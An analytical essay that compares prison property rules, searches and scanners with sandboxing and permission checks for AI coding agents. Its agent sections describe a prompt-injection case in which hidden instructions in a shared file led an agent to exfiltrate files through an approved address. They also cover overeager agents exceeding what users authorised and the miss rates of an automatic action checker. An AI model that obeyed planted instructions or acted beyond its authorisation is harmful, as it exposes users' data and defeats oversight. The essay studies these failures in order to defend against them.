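Neither of the 1996 letters included figures on whether searches had improved. The reasoning is still persuasive, since more property takes longer to search, but this evidence doesn't show how many finds the limit produced or how many weapons it deterred.

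The number of exemptions has also grown, from four in the May 1996 letter to ten in the current framework. The ten include disability aids, a musical instrument, posters and, where a prison permits birds, one birdcage. Religious artefacts counted towards the limit in 1996 but no longer do. Each exemption has a decent reason but gives officers more to search. For two of them, baby items and items that help transgender prisoners live in their gender, HMPPS asks governors to ensure that the quantity doesn't "impede effective searching".

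Only 22 percent of the prisoners who answered the inspectors' surveys in 2024–25 said they could get stored property promptly when they needed it. In category B training prisons, the share was 10 percent. HM Inspectorate of Prisons cites a finding by the volunteers who monitor prisons that losing or damaging someone's property can trigger self-harm and violence. Property rules meant to make prisons safer may therefore cause some self-harm and violence when staff apply them badly.

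### Items approved singly and used together

Prison managers approve goods one at a time. HMPPS's *Prison Retail Policy Framework* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, sets out the procedure for the prison shop, which is a source of weapon material. A prison may propose up to ten new products a quarter for the national list. National security, safety and policy teams review each proposal and may have the product tested. Each prison then does its own security checks before adding any product to its local list.

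But prisoners can use the products together. A list of *n* items contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 groups of three, so the number of combinations grows much faster than the list.

| Items on the list | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 30 | 435 | 4,060 |
| 60 | 1,770 | 34,220 |

Doubling the list from 30 products to 60 multiplies the number of possible pairs by about four and the number of possible triples by more than eight. If a prison with 60 products added its full quarterly quota of ten, staff would have ten products to examine, but prisoners would gain 645 new pairs and 20,520 new triples.

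Nearly all of these combinations are harmless. Soap, a notebook and a packet of biscuits are no more dangerous together than apart, and an experienced officer can dismiss whole groups at a glance. But the count leaves out quantities, as well as parts of the building that aren't on any list, such as ceiling vents and light fittings. It is best used to show how the reviewer's job grows as the list gets longer, and how little you can learn about the set by checking each item carefully. For example, prisoners brew alcohol in their cells from ordinary foods sold in the prison shop.

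Prisons deal with this by banning any altered object, however the prisoner made it, so the rule covers combinations that nobody foresaw. But the rule applies only after the prisoner has made the object, and it works only if an officer finds it, which is another reason to make sure officers can search the cell.

### Confidential legal mail

Some permitted items are channels that can carry things nobody approved. Letters between prisoners and their lawyers are the hardest case because the prison must allow them and must not read them. The prisoner may be suing the prison or appealing his conviction.

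The law protects legal mail by restricting inspection. In England and Wales, staff may open a letter from a prisoner's lawyer only if they have reasonable cause to believe that it contains something illicit, threatens security or safety, or is criminal in nature. In American federal prisons, staff open properly marked legal mail in front of the prisoner and check it for physical contraband, but they may not read or copy it. Some prisons scan or photocopy ordinary letters to keep out drugs, but doing the same with legal mail would expose the contents that the law protects.

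Anyone who can make an envelope look like a lawyer's gets the protection given to a lawyer's mail. Staff can guard against this without reading the contents, for instance by phoning the law firm to ask whether it sent the letter. This checks only the sender, so a real lawyer, or someone in the lawyer's office, could still have enclosed something forbidden.

The Federal Bureau of Prisons has had to address the same weakness in its baggage rules. A prisoner who transfers may normally send two boxes of property at public expense, and legal papers don't count towards the two. Each box of legal papers must be labeled "Legal Material", and it loses the exemption if it contains anything else. Otherwise, prisoners could get around the limit by packing other belongings, such as spare shoes, in boxes labeled as legal papers. Staff can still rely on the label only if they search the box thoroughly.

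### An approved address

Agent sandboxes also have allowlists. The most common kind lists the internet addresses that programs inside the sandbox may contact. Anthropic's office agent Claude Cowork, which runs code in a virtual machine, had such a list. It included the address of Anthropic's service, which the product needs to work.

An outside researcher reported a way round the list. A file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and a credential for a stranger's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's service using the stranger's credential. The proxy, a program that checks outgoing traffic, let the upload through because the address was approved, and the files arrived in the stranger's account. Anthropic concluded that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated".

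The engineers, who had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, concluded that each entry is a "capability grant" because it gives the agent every function it can reach through that address. Anthropic's service answers questions put to a model, but it also stores files for anyone with an account. Approving its address had therefore also allowed uploads to all those accounts, which nobody had considered at the time. Mailroom staff would make the same mistake if they checked that a letter was going to a law firm but not whose file it would end up in.

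Anthropic fixed the fault by having a proxy inside the virtual machine pass requests to its service only if they also carry the token for that machine's own session, so a stranger's credential no longer works. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. The check has to run inside the virtual machine because, at the server, requests from Cowork look the same as any other customer's. The drawback is presumably that the check is closer to any code that takes over the whole virtual machine than it would be if it ran outside.

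After that repair, the entry on Cowork's list resembled the entry for a radio on a prison's property list, because it covered who was using the thing as well as the thing itself. Prisons added such conditions over decades, as people lent, sold and altered their property. Software engineers can add them faster, but here they learned from an outsider's report that one was missing.

Wang and Zheng make the same point about agents in general, calling filtering by network address "necessary but not sufficient". Without it, a misled agent could send files to any computer on the internet. But a program allowed to contact an AI company's service may still reach something an attacker controls through the same address. Their sandbox, Sandlock, can apply finer rules, such as ones that distinguish fetching a page from submitting data, or one section of a site from another.

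Finer rules are harder to enforce because most internet traffic is encrypted, so a sandbox can see where a message is going but not what it asks for. To check the request, Sandlock has to decrypt the message and encrypt it again, which works only if the programs inside the sandbox accept a special certificate. Otherwise it checks only the destination. Unlike a prisoner's letters to a lawyer, this traffic is not protected by legal privilege, although a company may have its own reasons for not wanting it opened.

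A rule about functions might not have stopped the Cowork upload either. If the product needs to upload files, the legitimate request and the theft use the same function at the same address, and only the account differs. If it doesn't, blocking uploads altogether is simpler. Someone has to know the product well enough to tell which case applies.

### Commands and tools that do more than their names suggest

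Engineers can also list the commands an agent may run, but these lists are weaker. A standard program for finding files can, with the right options, start another program that deletes the files it finds. An engineer who approves the first program because searching is harmless has therefore also approved the deletion. Anthropic uses a command of this type as an example of something an office worker should not have to judge.

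Rules based on names are also easy to evade. Sandlock can check each program's name and arguments as it starts, but Wang and Zheng treat this as a signal, not a barrier, because hostile code can rename a forbidden tool or write its own version. The barrier has to limit what any program can access, whatever its name. A list of commands can still help catch accidents.

A tool can also change after someone approves it. Prisons treat an altered radio as contraband because the permission covered the radio in its original form. Anthropic distinguishes between tools installed on the user's machine, which an engineer can read and pin to one version, and tools that run on a remote server, whose behaviour may change at any time. Pinning the version assures a developer that the tool is still in the form that was approved. Developers can't do this with a remote tool. Anthropic recommends treating any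 remote tool that its own reviewers don't monitor as untrusted, and trying it on fake data first.

### Separating the stages of a job

Wang and Zheng most fear the combination of private data, a channel out, and material from strangers, which is a triple in the sense of the table above. An engineer might approve each part separately and never notice that the agent has all three. This combination is one of the few triples that people have identified in advance, so they can design against it.

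Wang and Zheng's remedy is to split a job into stages so that no stage has access to both the network and material from strangers. Sandlock gives each stage its own rules about files and the network, and connects the stages with pipes, which carry the output of one program into the next.

In the delivery-fee repair, the description of the fault may have come from a customer, so it could contain hidden instructions. A reading stage with no network access would read the description and the shop's source code, and work out that the repair needs a newer version of a library. A download stage would then receive the library's name and fetch it, without seeing the customer's text or the code. Hidden instructions might still mislead the reading stage and spoil the repair, but they could not make that stage send the code anywhere.

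The pipe is also a permitted channel. If it accepts any text, a copied password can travel through it to the download stage and out to the internet, so it should carry only something narrow, such as one name from a set of known libraries. The downloaded library also comes from strangers and may run its own code during installation. The download stage therefore does handle untrusted material, but it is safe because it holds no private data worth stealing.

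Prisons make a cruder separation when they allow a tool in the workshop and forbid it on the wing. A prisoner can use the tool at work and mix with other prisoners on the wing, but he can't do both at once, provided that officers search him when he leaves the workshop. Whatever passes through a pipe between two stages of an AI system needs to be checked in the same way.

Splitting jobs would be impractical if each sandbox took long to start, since an agent may run dozens of commands a minute. Wang and Zheng measured startup times of about 6 milliseconds for Sandlock and roughly 300 for Docker, a common way of isolating programs. The results they highlight show that Sandlock starts fast enough for developers to separate stages, but not how well the separation resists a determined attacker.

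### A volume limit for an agent

The box of 70 by 55 by 25 centimetres limits a prisoner's property so that whoever checks it can look at everything. Developers could limit an agent's workspace, the length of its sessions and the number of its tools for the same reason.

For an agent, the closest equivalent to a limit on property is a small workspace. If the agent in the delivery-fee example can reach only the folder with the fee calculation, a reviewer has far less to inspect afterwards than if it can reach the developer's whole disk. Sandlock can also hold back an agent's file changes until someone has previewed them and chosen to keep or discard them. A developer can read changes to three files in a few minutes, but will probably only skim changes to 300, as an officer would with 400 magazines.

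Short sessions limit what can build up. Anthropic's chat product discards its container at the end of each session, which is like clearing a cell every night. But the company reports that agents are keeping more material between sessions, including notes, shared folders and the records of scheduled tasks. If an attacker gets an instruction into any of these, the agent will load it at the start of every session. Wiping everything removes the instruction, but it also removes whatever the agent had recorded about the project, which the agent then has to work out again.

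Fewer tools mean fewer combinations. Going from 30 tools to 10 removes about 90 percent of the pairs and 97 percent of the triples. But this arithmetic holds only if each tool does one thing. A shell counts as a single tool and can start hundreds of programs, so replacing ten narrow tools with one shell would shorten the list while making the agent much less restricted.

Volume is a weak guide to danger in a cell, since a razor blade fits in any box, and it is weaker still in software. A cap on outgoing data would slow the theft of a large customer database but would not stop the theft of a password, which takes up only a few dozen characters. Software can also scan a large workspace in seconds, so the limits matter most where a human has to read the result, or where a monitoring program becomes less accurate as the material gets longer. As with the two boxes in 1996, the case for these limits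 rests on reasoning about the inspector's time, not on measured results.

### Work that nobody can list in advance

A prison shop can work from a list because its customers want much the same things every week. An agent may get a different job every hour, and it decides how to do the job as it goes. Wang and Zheng accept that no list written in advance could cover every command and destination this work turns out to need. This is why fixed sandboxes tend to be too strict or too loose, a problem Joos and Pradel complained about.

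Sandlock allows the rules to tighten while the agent works. It reports certain events to the program that runs the agent, and that program can withdraw permissions immediately. In the delivery-fee repair, the agent could have network access while it installs the library, then lose it for the rest of the run once the tests start. The developer has to predict only that installation comes before testing, not which library or tests will be involved. The program running the agent also has information that no fixed list contains, such as which tool the agent has just requested and what the previous step did.

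This deals with permissions that the agent has finished using, but it helps less when a permission turns out to be missing. If the tests reveal that the repair needs a second library, somebody has to approve a new stage with network access. Prisons also have procedures for exceptions, which need staff to run them. A prisoner at Garth told inspectors in November 2024 that people regularly waited 10 to 21 days for their property, mostly because of delays in scanning incoming items, but also because managers moved officers from reception to other duties. Software can grant an exception in a second, but someone must first decide who may grant it.

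Claude Code at first asked the user's permission to write files, run commands or use the network. When Anthropic added the sandbox, with the network off by default, these requests fell by 84 percent. Most of what the agent tried to do evidently fitted within limits that the engineers had set without knowing the task. But the figure counts interruptions rather than finished jobs, and the remaining requests probably included many of the riskier ones, since some were for network access.

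A list that is too short also has the advantage that people notice, because the job fails and the developer complains. Someone then adds an entry, but nobody complains about a list that is too long until something goes wrong, as with Cowork's approved address. Lists therefore tend to grow, as the exemptions from the two-box limit did, and every addition creates new combinations of permitted items. Under the new retail rules, prisons must review their shop lists at least once a quarter. A developer could do the same with an agent's addresses and tools, and has better records than a prison does. If the log shows no contact with an address for three months, the developer can remove it from the list and see whether anything breaks.

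## What searches and scanners find and miss

A list of permitted property has little effect unless somebody checks what prisoners have, and the two-box limit exists mainly to make checking practical. In a pat search officers run their hands over a prisoner's clothes, and in a strip search they make him undress and look him over. They also search cells, open letters and bring in dogs. Metal detectors catch blades but miss drugs and hard plastic. Whole-body X-ray scanners show objects under clothing and also inside the body, where a strip search can't reach.

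### How 301 prisons search

The American survey of 301 state prisons asked which methods each prison used in 2018, and on whom.

| Share of prisons using the method | On prisoners | On visitors | On officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell search | 98% | – | – |
| Random pat search | 97% | 22% | 85% |
| Random strip search | 94% | – | – |
| Regular pat search | 93% | 93% | 81% |
| Regular strip search | 91% | – | – |
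| Dogs | 79% | 51% | 67% |
| Walk-through metal detector | 69% | 80% | 75% |
| X-ray inspection system | 48% | 57% | 57% |
| Whole-body scanner | 8% | 8% | 6% |

Almost every prison relied on officers searching by hand and by eye. Few had machines that can show the inside of a body, though 27 percent had chairs that detect metal hidden in body cavities. Nearly all the prisons opened and searched all social mail, and 84 percent said they did the same with all legal mail.

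The survey asked only whether a prison used a method, so a prison that strip-searched a few men a month gave the same answer as one that strip-searched everyone after every visit. Staff told Peterson and colleagues that physical searches and investigations remained among the most effective methods, with machines as a supplement, partly because legal limits on radiation make it hard for body scanners to show small nonmetal objects.

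### Why more controls go with more finds

Peterson and colleagues also looked for features of a prison that went with more finds. Their model covered 282 of the prisons and allowed for population, crowding, security level and differences between states, among other things. Each additional kind of control went with about 15 percent more finds (the coefficient was 0.137, and *e* to the power 0.137 is about 1.15), with a margin of error from roughly 6 to 24 percent. The increase was about 16 percent for weapons, 21 percent for drugs and 29 percent for phones.

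Finds can rise after a prison buys a scanner even if no more contraband is coming in, because the number of finds is the amount of contraband multiplied by the share that officers discover. A new control can change both. Suppose 100 forbidden items enter a prison each month and officers find 30 of them. A new scanner raises the share they find to 50 percent and also deters smugglers from bringing in 40 of the 100 items. Officers then find half of 60, which is still 30. The number of items left in circulation has fallen from 70 to 30, but a governor who looked only at finds would conclude that the scanner had done nothing.

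Prisons with more contraband have more reason to buy controls, which is the explanation Peterson and colleagues suggest. A survey of a single year can't confirm it. That would require figures from before and after each purchase, and from similar prisons that bought nothing.

In the same model, prisons with more officers per prisoner reported fewer finds. If finds depended only on effort, prisons with more officers should have reported more. The officers' presence may deter smuggling, or the well-staffed prisons may have been calmer to begin with. Peterson and colleagues advise the same caution about this result.

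### Scanners in New South Wales and England

Corrective Services New South Wales had figures from before and after it installed whole-body scanners. It began installing them in 2019 and eventually had 66 in 24 prisons. *Full body x-ray scanners at NSW correctional centres* (Barkworth, Chong and Howard, 2024) reports 392,300 scans up to October 2023, about 285,000 of prisoners and 108,000 of visitors.

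| Average weekly rate | Before scanners | After scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband incidents per 100 prisoners | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Drug-related items per 100 prisoners | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Contraband incidents per 100 visitors | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The rates for prisoners were already falling when the scanners arrived, and kept falling for about a year. Barkworth and colleagues found little change they could attribute to the scanners. Prisoners had hidden something inside their bodies in 6.7 percent of incidents before the scanners arrived and 6.2 percent after, though scanners should be best at exposing this kind of concealment.

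The visitors' figures are more suggestive. Detections jumped in the week that prisons started scanning visitors and then dropped, as you would expect if the scanners caught people who did not know about them and others then heard. Detections among visitors had also jumped about a year earlier, when prisons started scanning prisoners. Barkworth and colleagues think that officers were catching prisoners as they left the visiting room and recording the incident against the visitor who had presumably handed over the contraband.

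The researchers did not try to test cause and effect. Covid restrictions overlapped with the installations, and when visitor scanning began, there were only about a fifth as many visits as before the pandemic. The prisons also got their scanners at around the same time, leaving no comparison group. Officers did not have to record whether a scanner had led to a find, so the 2.2 percent of prisoners' incidents credited to scanners and other electronic devices is probably an undercount.

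A scanner at the gate can't detect a parcel thrown over the wall. Even a very good scanner might barely change a prison's total number of finds, because officers make many of them in cells and yards.

In England and Wales, the government put 75 scanners into 74 closed men's prisons between July 2020 and October 2021. Under its rules, officers may scan a prisoner only if they suspect that he has hidden something inside his body and no other search would reveal it. The UK government's *Prison Security Investment Programme* (2023) reports 434,968 scans up to October 2023, of which 46,925 (10.8 percent) were positive. That is roughly five scans a day at each prison, so officers seem to have suspected many prisoners, although some prisons counted repeat scans of the same man separately.

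In *Prisons*, Richards (2025), answering for the Ministry of Justice, told Parliament that the scanners had produced over 53,000 positive indications by March 2024 and that this "demonstrates the clear impact they are having". A positive indication is only an image that looks suspicious, and the government's statisticians don't count it as a find. The total shows that officers used the scanners, but not how many of the images showed contraband or whether less of it reached the wings. The government has also published an evaluation of the programme, which is a better place to look for an effect.

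### What strip searches turn up

Strip searches have a clearer record because officers write down each search and its result. *Strip searching practices in Western Australian prisons* (2019), from the Office of the Inspector of Custodial Services, is the most thorough account. In five years, officers in the state carried out almost 900,000 strip searches of prisoners and found 571 items, about one for every 1,500 searches. Ninety-nine were drugs, alcohol or similar substances, 63 were weapons, needles or tattooing equipment, and one was a phone. The inspector estimated that the searches cost at least A$1 million a year, which over five years comes to nearly A$9,000 per item.

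Officers had a specific reason for suspicion in only 3 percent of the searches. They did the rest because a rule required it, for instance after a visit or a transfer. They searched 32 prisoners more than 200 times each in a single year, over 8,900 searches in all, and found one item.

Searches elsewhere in Australia also rarely find contraband, though the rates vary. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Total control* reports about 12,400 strip searches of women in Victoria in one year, which found 14 items, mostly tobacco. The Guardian's *"Degrading" prison strip-searches rarely find anything and should be banned, advocates say* (2026) reports a more recent analysis by the centre, in which 0.58 percent of searches found contraband, nearly ten times the Western Australian rate.

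A low yield may mean that prisoners carried nothing, perhaps because the searches deterred them, or that officers missed what they carried. Officers in Western Australia did miss some things. In July 2018 a man arrived at Hakea Prison after at least two strip searches and several pat searches that day, and staff later found a live bullet in a washing machine while dealing with his belongings. A metal detector would probably have detected it.

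The deterrence argument is harder to settle. It is the main defence of the practice, and a government speaker made it to the Victorian parliament in an exchange reproduced in Rachel Payne's *End prison strip searches*. The way to test it is to do fewer searches and see whether contraband increases. Several places have done this:

- Banksia Hill, Western Australia's youth detention centre, cut strip searches from 9,067 in 2015 to 1,765 in 2018. Staff found contraband eight times in the first of those years and seven times in the last, counting every kind of search.
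- Boronia, a small open-style women's prison in the same state, had largely stopped strip searches by the end of 2015. Staff found no contraband on residents in the years before or after.
- Women's prisons in Victoria cut strip searches from about 21,000 to 14,000 in a pilot that began in 2003, replacing routine searches with random and targeted ones. Contraband finds fell by half and positive urine tests by 40 percent. The Human Rights Law Centre (2025) adds that behavioural incidents also fell.
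- Five women's prisons in England reduced strip searches for 18 months from 2007 and used drug-trace scanners instead. The prison service later said there was no evidence of more smuggling.

The drug tests are the most useful evidence here, because officers may find less contraband simply by searching less. But none of these was a controlled trial. The prisons held women or children, and most were small, so a high-security men's prison might respond differently. Several also brought in other checks at the same time, so the results may show only that prisons can replace strip searches, not that they can drop them without a replacement. Still, if routine strip searches were a strong deterrent, contraband should have risen in at least one of these places, and the inspector found no case of it.

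In September 2018, after rumours that women were leaving Western Australia's Melaleuca remand prison with forbidden items, staff carried out almost 150 more strip searches than in the previous month. They found a cigarette on one woman, who was allowed to have it in the prison but not to take it to her medical appointment.

Strip searches also do harm. Many prisoners have suffered sexual or physical abuse, and a strip search can make them relive it. AAP's *Human rights advocates demand end to strip searches* quotes advocates in Queensland saying the searches leave women feeling "violated, demeaned and dehumanised". Of 523 prison staff who answered the Western Australian inspector's survey, 48 percent had seen someone react badly to a strip search. In August 2017, officers strip-searched an Aboriginal man with an intellectual impairment twice in under two hours as he passed through one prison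 on his way to another, although he had never left secure custody. He refused a third search when he arrived, and eight officers restrained him and cut off his clothes. The prison then punished him for resisting.

Yet 56 percent of the staff in the survey ranked strip searches as the most effective way to find contraband on a person. An officer who finds a blade in a strip search will remember it, but he can't notice what he missed. This is a reason to be careful with the American staff's view that searches by hand work best, although they could be wrong about strip searches and still right about pat searches and cell searches.

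Machines have replaced some searches. At the Dame Phyllis Frost Centre, the women's prison in Melbourne, routine strip searches around visits had found no illicit drugs in a year, according to the Victorian Ombudsman's *Concern about routine strip searching and high incidence of force and restraint*. The prison then introduced a body scanner and saliva tests, and the Premier of Victoria announced that the prison had done 20,000 fewer searches over 18 months. In New South Wales, officers and prisoners thought scanners were no better than strip searches at finding drugs but preferred them because they were less unpleasant, which may be the best-supported argument for buying one.

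### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms if few people are carrying anything. Suppose 1,000 people pass through a gate and 20 of them (2 percent) have contraband. The scanner detects 90 percent of carriers and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It flags 18 carriers, misses two, and flags 49 of the 980 people who have nothing. Only 27 percent of the 67 people it flags are carrying contraband.

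That share depends heavily on the base rate, the proportion of people who are in fact carrying.

| Carriers among 1,000 people | Carriers flagged | Others flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |

The scanner is the same in every row, so officers can get from the first row to the last only by choosing whom to scan. This is the practical reason to search on suspicion. But a prisoner nobody suspects can then carry contraband freely, so most prisons add some random searches.

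The table also shows why 53,000 positive scans are hard to interpret. If the British scanners had the error rates assumed here, a positive rate of 10.8 percent would mean that about 7 percent of the men scanned were carrying something and that more than four in ten positive scans were false. If the scanners wrongly flagged only 1 percent of men carrying nothing, fewer than one in ten positive scans would be false. The published count doesn't include an error rate, so either could be true.

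In a prison, a false alarm from a scanner often leads to a strip search, so officers who trust the scanner too much can bring back some of the strip searches it replaced. In New South Wales, women seem to have had extra scans because bra straps looked suspicious in the images.

A second check removes most false alarms, but it also clears some carriers. If officers give the 67 flagged people another test with the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first test's, it will flag 16 of the 18 carriers and only two or three of the 49 others. Nearly nine in ten of the people still flagged are then carriers, but the number of carriers who get through rises from two to about four.

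### An inspection game

The base rate of carrying contraband is not fixed, because people decide whether to carry it partly by guessing their chance of getting caught. Game theorists model this as an inspection game. Rudolf Avenhaus and others have used such games to study arms control, and the political scientist George Tsebelis is known for using them to show that harsher penalties can lead inspectors to inspect less often without reducing violations.

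Suppose a prisoner gains *g* if he carries something undetected and loses *p* if officers catch him. Officers search him with probability *s*, and a search finds what he is carrying with probability *d*. His chance of getting caught is therefore *sd*, and his average payoff from carrying is (1 − *sd*)*g* − *sdp*. This falls below zero once the search rate *s* exceeds *g*/(*d*(*g* + *p*)). If the gain is 1, the penalty is 9 and searches detect 80 percent of what is there, the threshold is 1/(0.8 × 10), or 12.5 percent, which means searching one person in eight.

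The same formula shows when searching can't deter anyone. If prisoners hide things inside their bodies and a strip search finds only 5 percent of what they hide, the threshold is 200 percent, so carrying would still be worth the risk even if officers searched everyone every time. This may partly explain why Western Australian officers could strip-search men an average of 31 times a year without any visible effect on drug test results.

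Tsebelis's conclusion depends on the prison's choice as well as the prisoners'. Suppose a search costs the prison *c* and a find is worth *v*. If a share *q* of prisoners are carrying, a search yields *qdv* on average, so searching is worthwhile only when *q* is above *c*/(*dv*). With *c* = 1, *d* = 0.8 and *v* = 50, that threshold is 2.5 percent. When more prisoners than that are carrying, the prison searches more and some stop carrying. When fewer are, the prison searches less and carrying becomes attractive again. The only stable point is for 2.5 percent of prisoners to carry and for officers to search 12.5 percent.

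The share of prisoners who carry contraband settles at *c*/(*dv*), which does not depend on the penalty *p*. If the prison doubles the penalty to 18, prisoners carry less at first, so searches cost more than their finds are worth, and the prison cuts them until only 6.6 percent of prisoners are searched. Carrying is then as tempting as before, and 2.5 percent of prisoners carry again. The harsher penalty lets the prison search less but does not reduce contraband. To reduce contraband, the prison has to make searches cheaper or more accurate, or place more value on what they find.

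This argument assumes that prisons adjust their searches to what they yield, and many prisons don't. In Western Australia, a rulebook set most of the searches, and officers kept doing them though only one in 1,500 found anything. When the search rate is fixed, the penalty again affects whether prisoners carry contraband. If a rule has officers search 10 percent of prisoners, a penalty of 9 fails to deter them, because deterrence at that penalty takes a search rate of 12.5 percent, but a penalty of 18 succeeds. In the model, a prison that can commit to a fixed rate could stop carrying altogether. It would then have to keep paying for searches that find nothing, and justify them to inspectors.

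The model also assumes that each side knows what the other is doing. In practice, a prisoner can only guess how likely a search is to succeed, and the prison has to infer the number of carriers from its finds, which is unreliable for the reasons described above. So the exact percentages don't mean much, but the model is still useful as a warning that inspectors tend to relax when inspections stop turning anything up.

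### People who approve an agent's actions

Software can record and check everything an agent does in a sandbox, which isn't possible with a prisoner. The search rate can therefore be 100 percent, but this leaves open how well the checks work and how much they cost.

Claude Code at first relied on its users to check its actions by answering requests for permission. Anthropic found that users approved about 93 percent of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the number of requests grew, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the approval rate had reached 97 percent.

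A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 999 in 1,000 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 99.9 percent of all requests. To find out whether people were reading the requests, someone had to slip in a harmful one and see whether they approved it.

Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. At some point in each session, the text of one request changed to a plainly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

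Anthropic gave the same commands to its automatic checker, which blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The testers caught just six that the checker had let through, so using both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic sells the product, so it had an interest in this result. The testers worked in a test environment where none of their own files were at risk, and a developer at her own computer might read more carefully. I expect the gap to be smaller in real use, but it would have to shrink a lot before the human reviewers did better.

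The inspection game may explain why attentive people behave like this. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, reading each request takes ten seconds, and a careful reader catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones. The user then has to read for about three and a half hours for each dangerous request she catches. Approving requests without reading them is sensible on most days, but disastrous on the day a dangerous one arrives. The game also implies that users will watch an agent less closely the better it behaves.

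People do pay attention to requests that seem important. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent submits for approval, against 3 percent of requests for single actions. Reducing the number of trivial requests should therefore help, and the sandbox that cut requests by 84 percent may have improved review as well as saved time. If five of 1,000 requests are dangerous and the sandbox makes 840 of the harmless ones unnecessary, the dangerous share of the rest rises from 0.5 percent to about 3 percent. This is like moving down a row in the scanner table, provided that the user still sees the dangerous requests.

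### An automatic checker

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker, called auto mode, that uses a language model to decide whether an agent's action may go ahead. Actions that only read or search files skip the checker, as do edits inside the project's own folder. Everything else, including shell commands and network requests, goes to the checker, which works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the answer is no, the second reasons through the same material and makes the final decision.

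The checker sees what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do. The designers removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not persuade the checker. They also removed the contents of files and web pages the agent read, because these might contain a stranger's instructions. An officer does something similar when searching a cell without listening to the prisoner's account of it.

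Anthropic tested the checker on 52 real cases of overeager agents, which tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The checker missed 17 percent of these cases. It also wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. As an example of these rates at scale, an organisation's agents might take a million actions, 1,000 of them risky.

| Of 1,000 risky and 999,000 harmless actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
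|---|---|---|
| Risky actions caught | 934 | 830 |
| Risky actions missed | 66 | 170 |
| False alarms | 84,915 | 3,996 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 1% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 81,000 false alarms but lets 104 more risky actions through, the same trade-off as with the second test at the prison gate. Even then, five alarms in six are false. This would be intolerable if each one led to a strip search, but here the agent usually just has to try again with a safer method. Because false alarms do so little harm, checking everyone makes much more sense here than in a prison.

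The 170 missed actions are a rough estimate, because the figure of 1,000 risky actions is an assumption and the miss rate comes from only 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. It also depends on the kind of danger. The checker missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 11 percent of the plainly dangerous commands in the later study with the testers.

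Most of the misses Anthropic examined were errors about permission. The checker correctly identified an action as destructive but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A user might ask an agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the agent might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions, but no version helped more than it hurt. Prison officers rarely have this problem, because a phone in a cell is contraband regardless of anyone's intent.

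*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on tasks with deliberately unclear limits, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic did, partly because the checker skips edits to project files.

Anthropic has since improved the checker. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, planted artificial attacks in records of real coding work. After Anthropic made changes in response, the share of attacks the checker missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to mislead agents through hidden instructions, and none succeeded against the three Claude models it tested with the checker on. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against the latest Claude models without the checker, so this test shows more about the models than about the checker.

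Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4 percent of those with the checker. Users chose their own settings, and people who approve by hand may do different work, so the checker probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

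Counts of blocked actions have the same problem as counts of finds. Anthropic reports that the checker blocks something in about 10 percent of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, and offers this as evidence that the checker is "doing real work". At the rates above, most of those blocks could be false alarms. The experiment with the testers is much better evidence because Anthropic knew how many dangerous commands there were. Prisons can run similar tests by sending someone through the gate with a planted item, but a developer can run thousands overnight.

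The checker also doesn't deter an agent the way a search is supposed to deter a prisoner. A blocked agent loses only a little time, so the penalty in the inspection game is close to zero, and no rate of checking would remove the incentive to try a forbidden action. The checker has to stop the action itself, which it can do because it checks the action before it happens, whereas an officer usually finds a weapon after somebody has made it.

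If the checker misses 17 percent of risky actions, an agent that makes three equally risky attempts has a 43 percent chance of getting at least one through, assuming the checker's errors are independent. They probably aren't, since a checker that catches a danger once is likely to catch it again, and the agent has instructions not to look for a way round a refusal. Even so, Anthropic has the program stop relying on the checker and ask a human after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session.

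## How supply shifts when one route or product is blocked

After officers catch a man with a phone hidden inside his body, prisoners still want phones, and the next one may come over the wall. Criminologists call this shift displacement. Smugglers can change routes, for example by using drones instead of the visiting room. They can also change the goods, for example by replacing a drug that tests detect with one that tests miss, or keep the same route and goods but hide the goods better. Finds on the blocked route fall whether or not less contraband gets in, so a governor who watches only that route is likely to overestimate how well the measure works.

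### Counting what moves

Suppose smugglers send 100 parcels a month into a prison: 50 with visitors, 30 in the post and 20 over the wall. The prison then completely blocks the visitor route. If smugglers shift 60 percent of those 50 parcels to the other two routes, those routes gain 30 parcels and the monthly total falls by 20.

| Share of blocked parcels that move | Parcels on the other two routes | Net fall |
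|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| 60% | 80 | 20 |
| All | 100 | 0 |

The number of parcels found would exaggerate the improvement. Suppose officers discover 40 percent of the parcels visitors carry but only 10 percent of the rest. After the closure, the number they find each month falls from 25 to eight, a drop of 68 percent. The number reaching prisoners falls only from 75 to 72, because parcels have moved to routes officers watch less closely.

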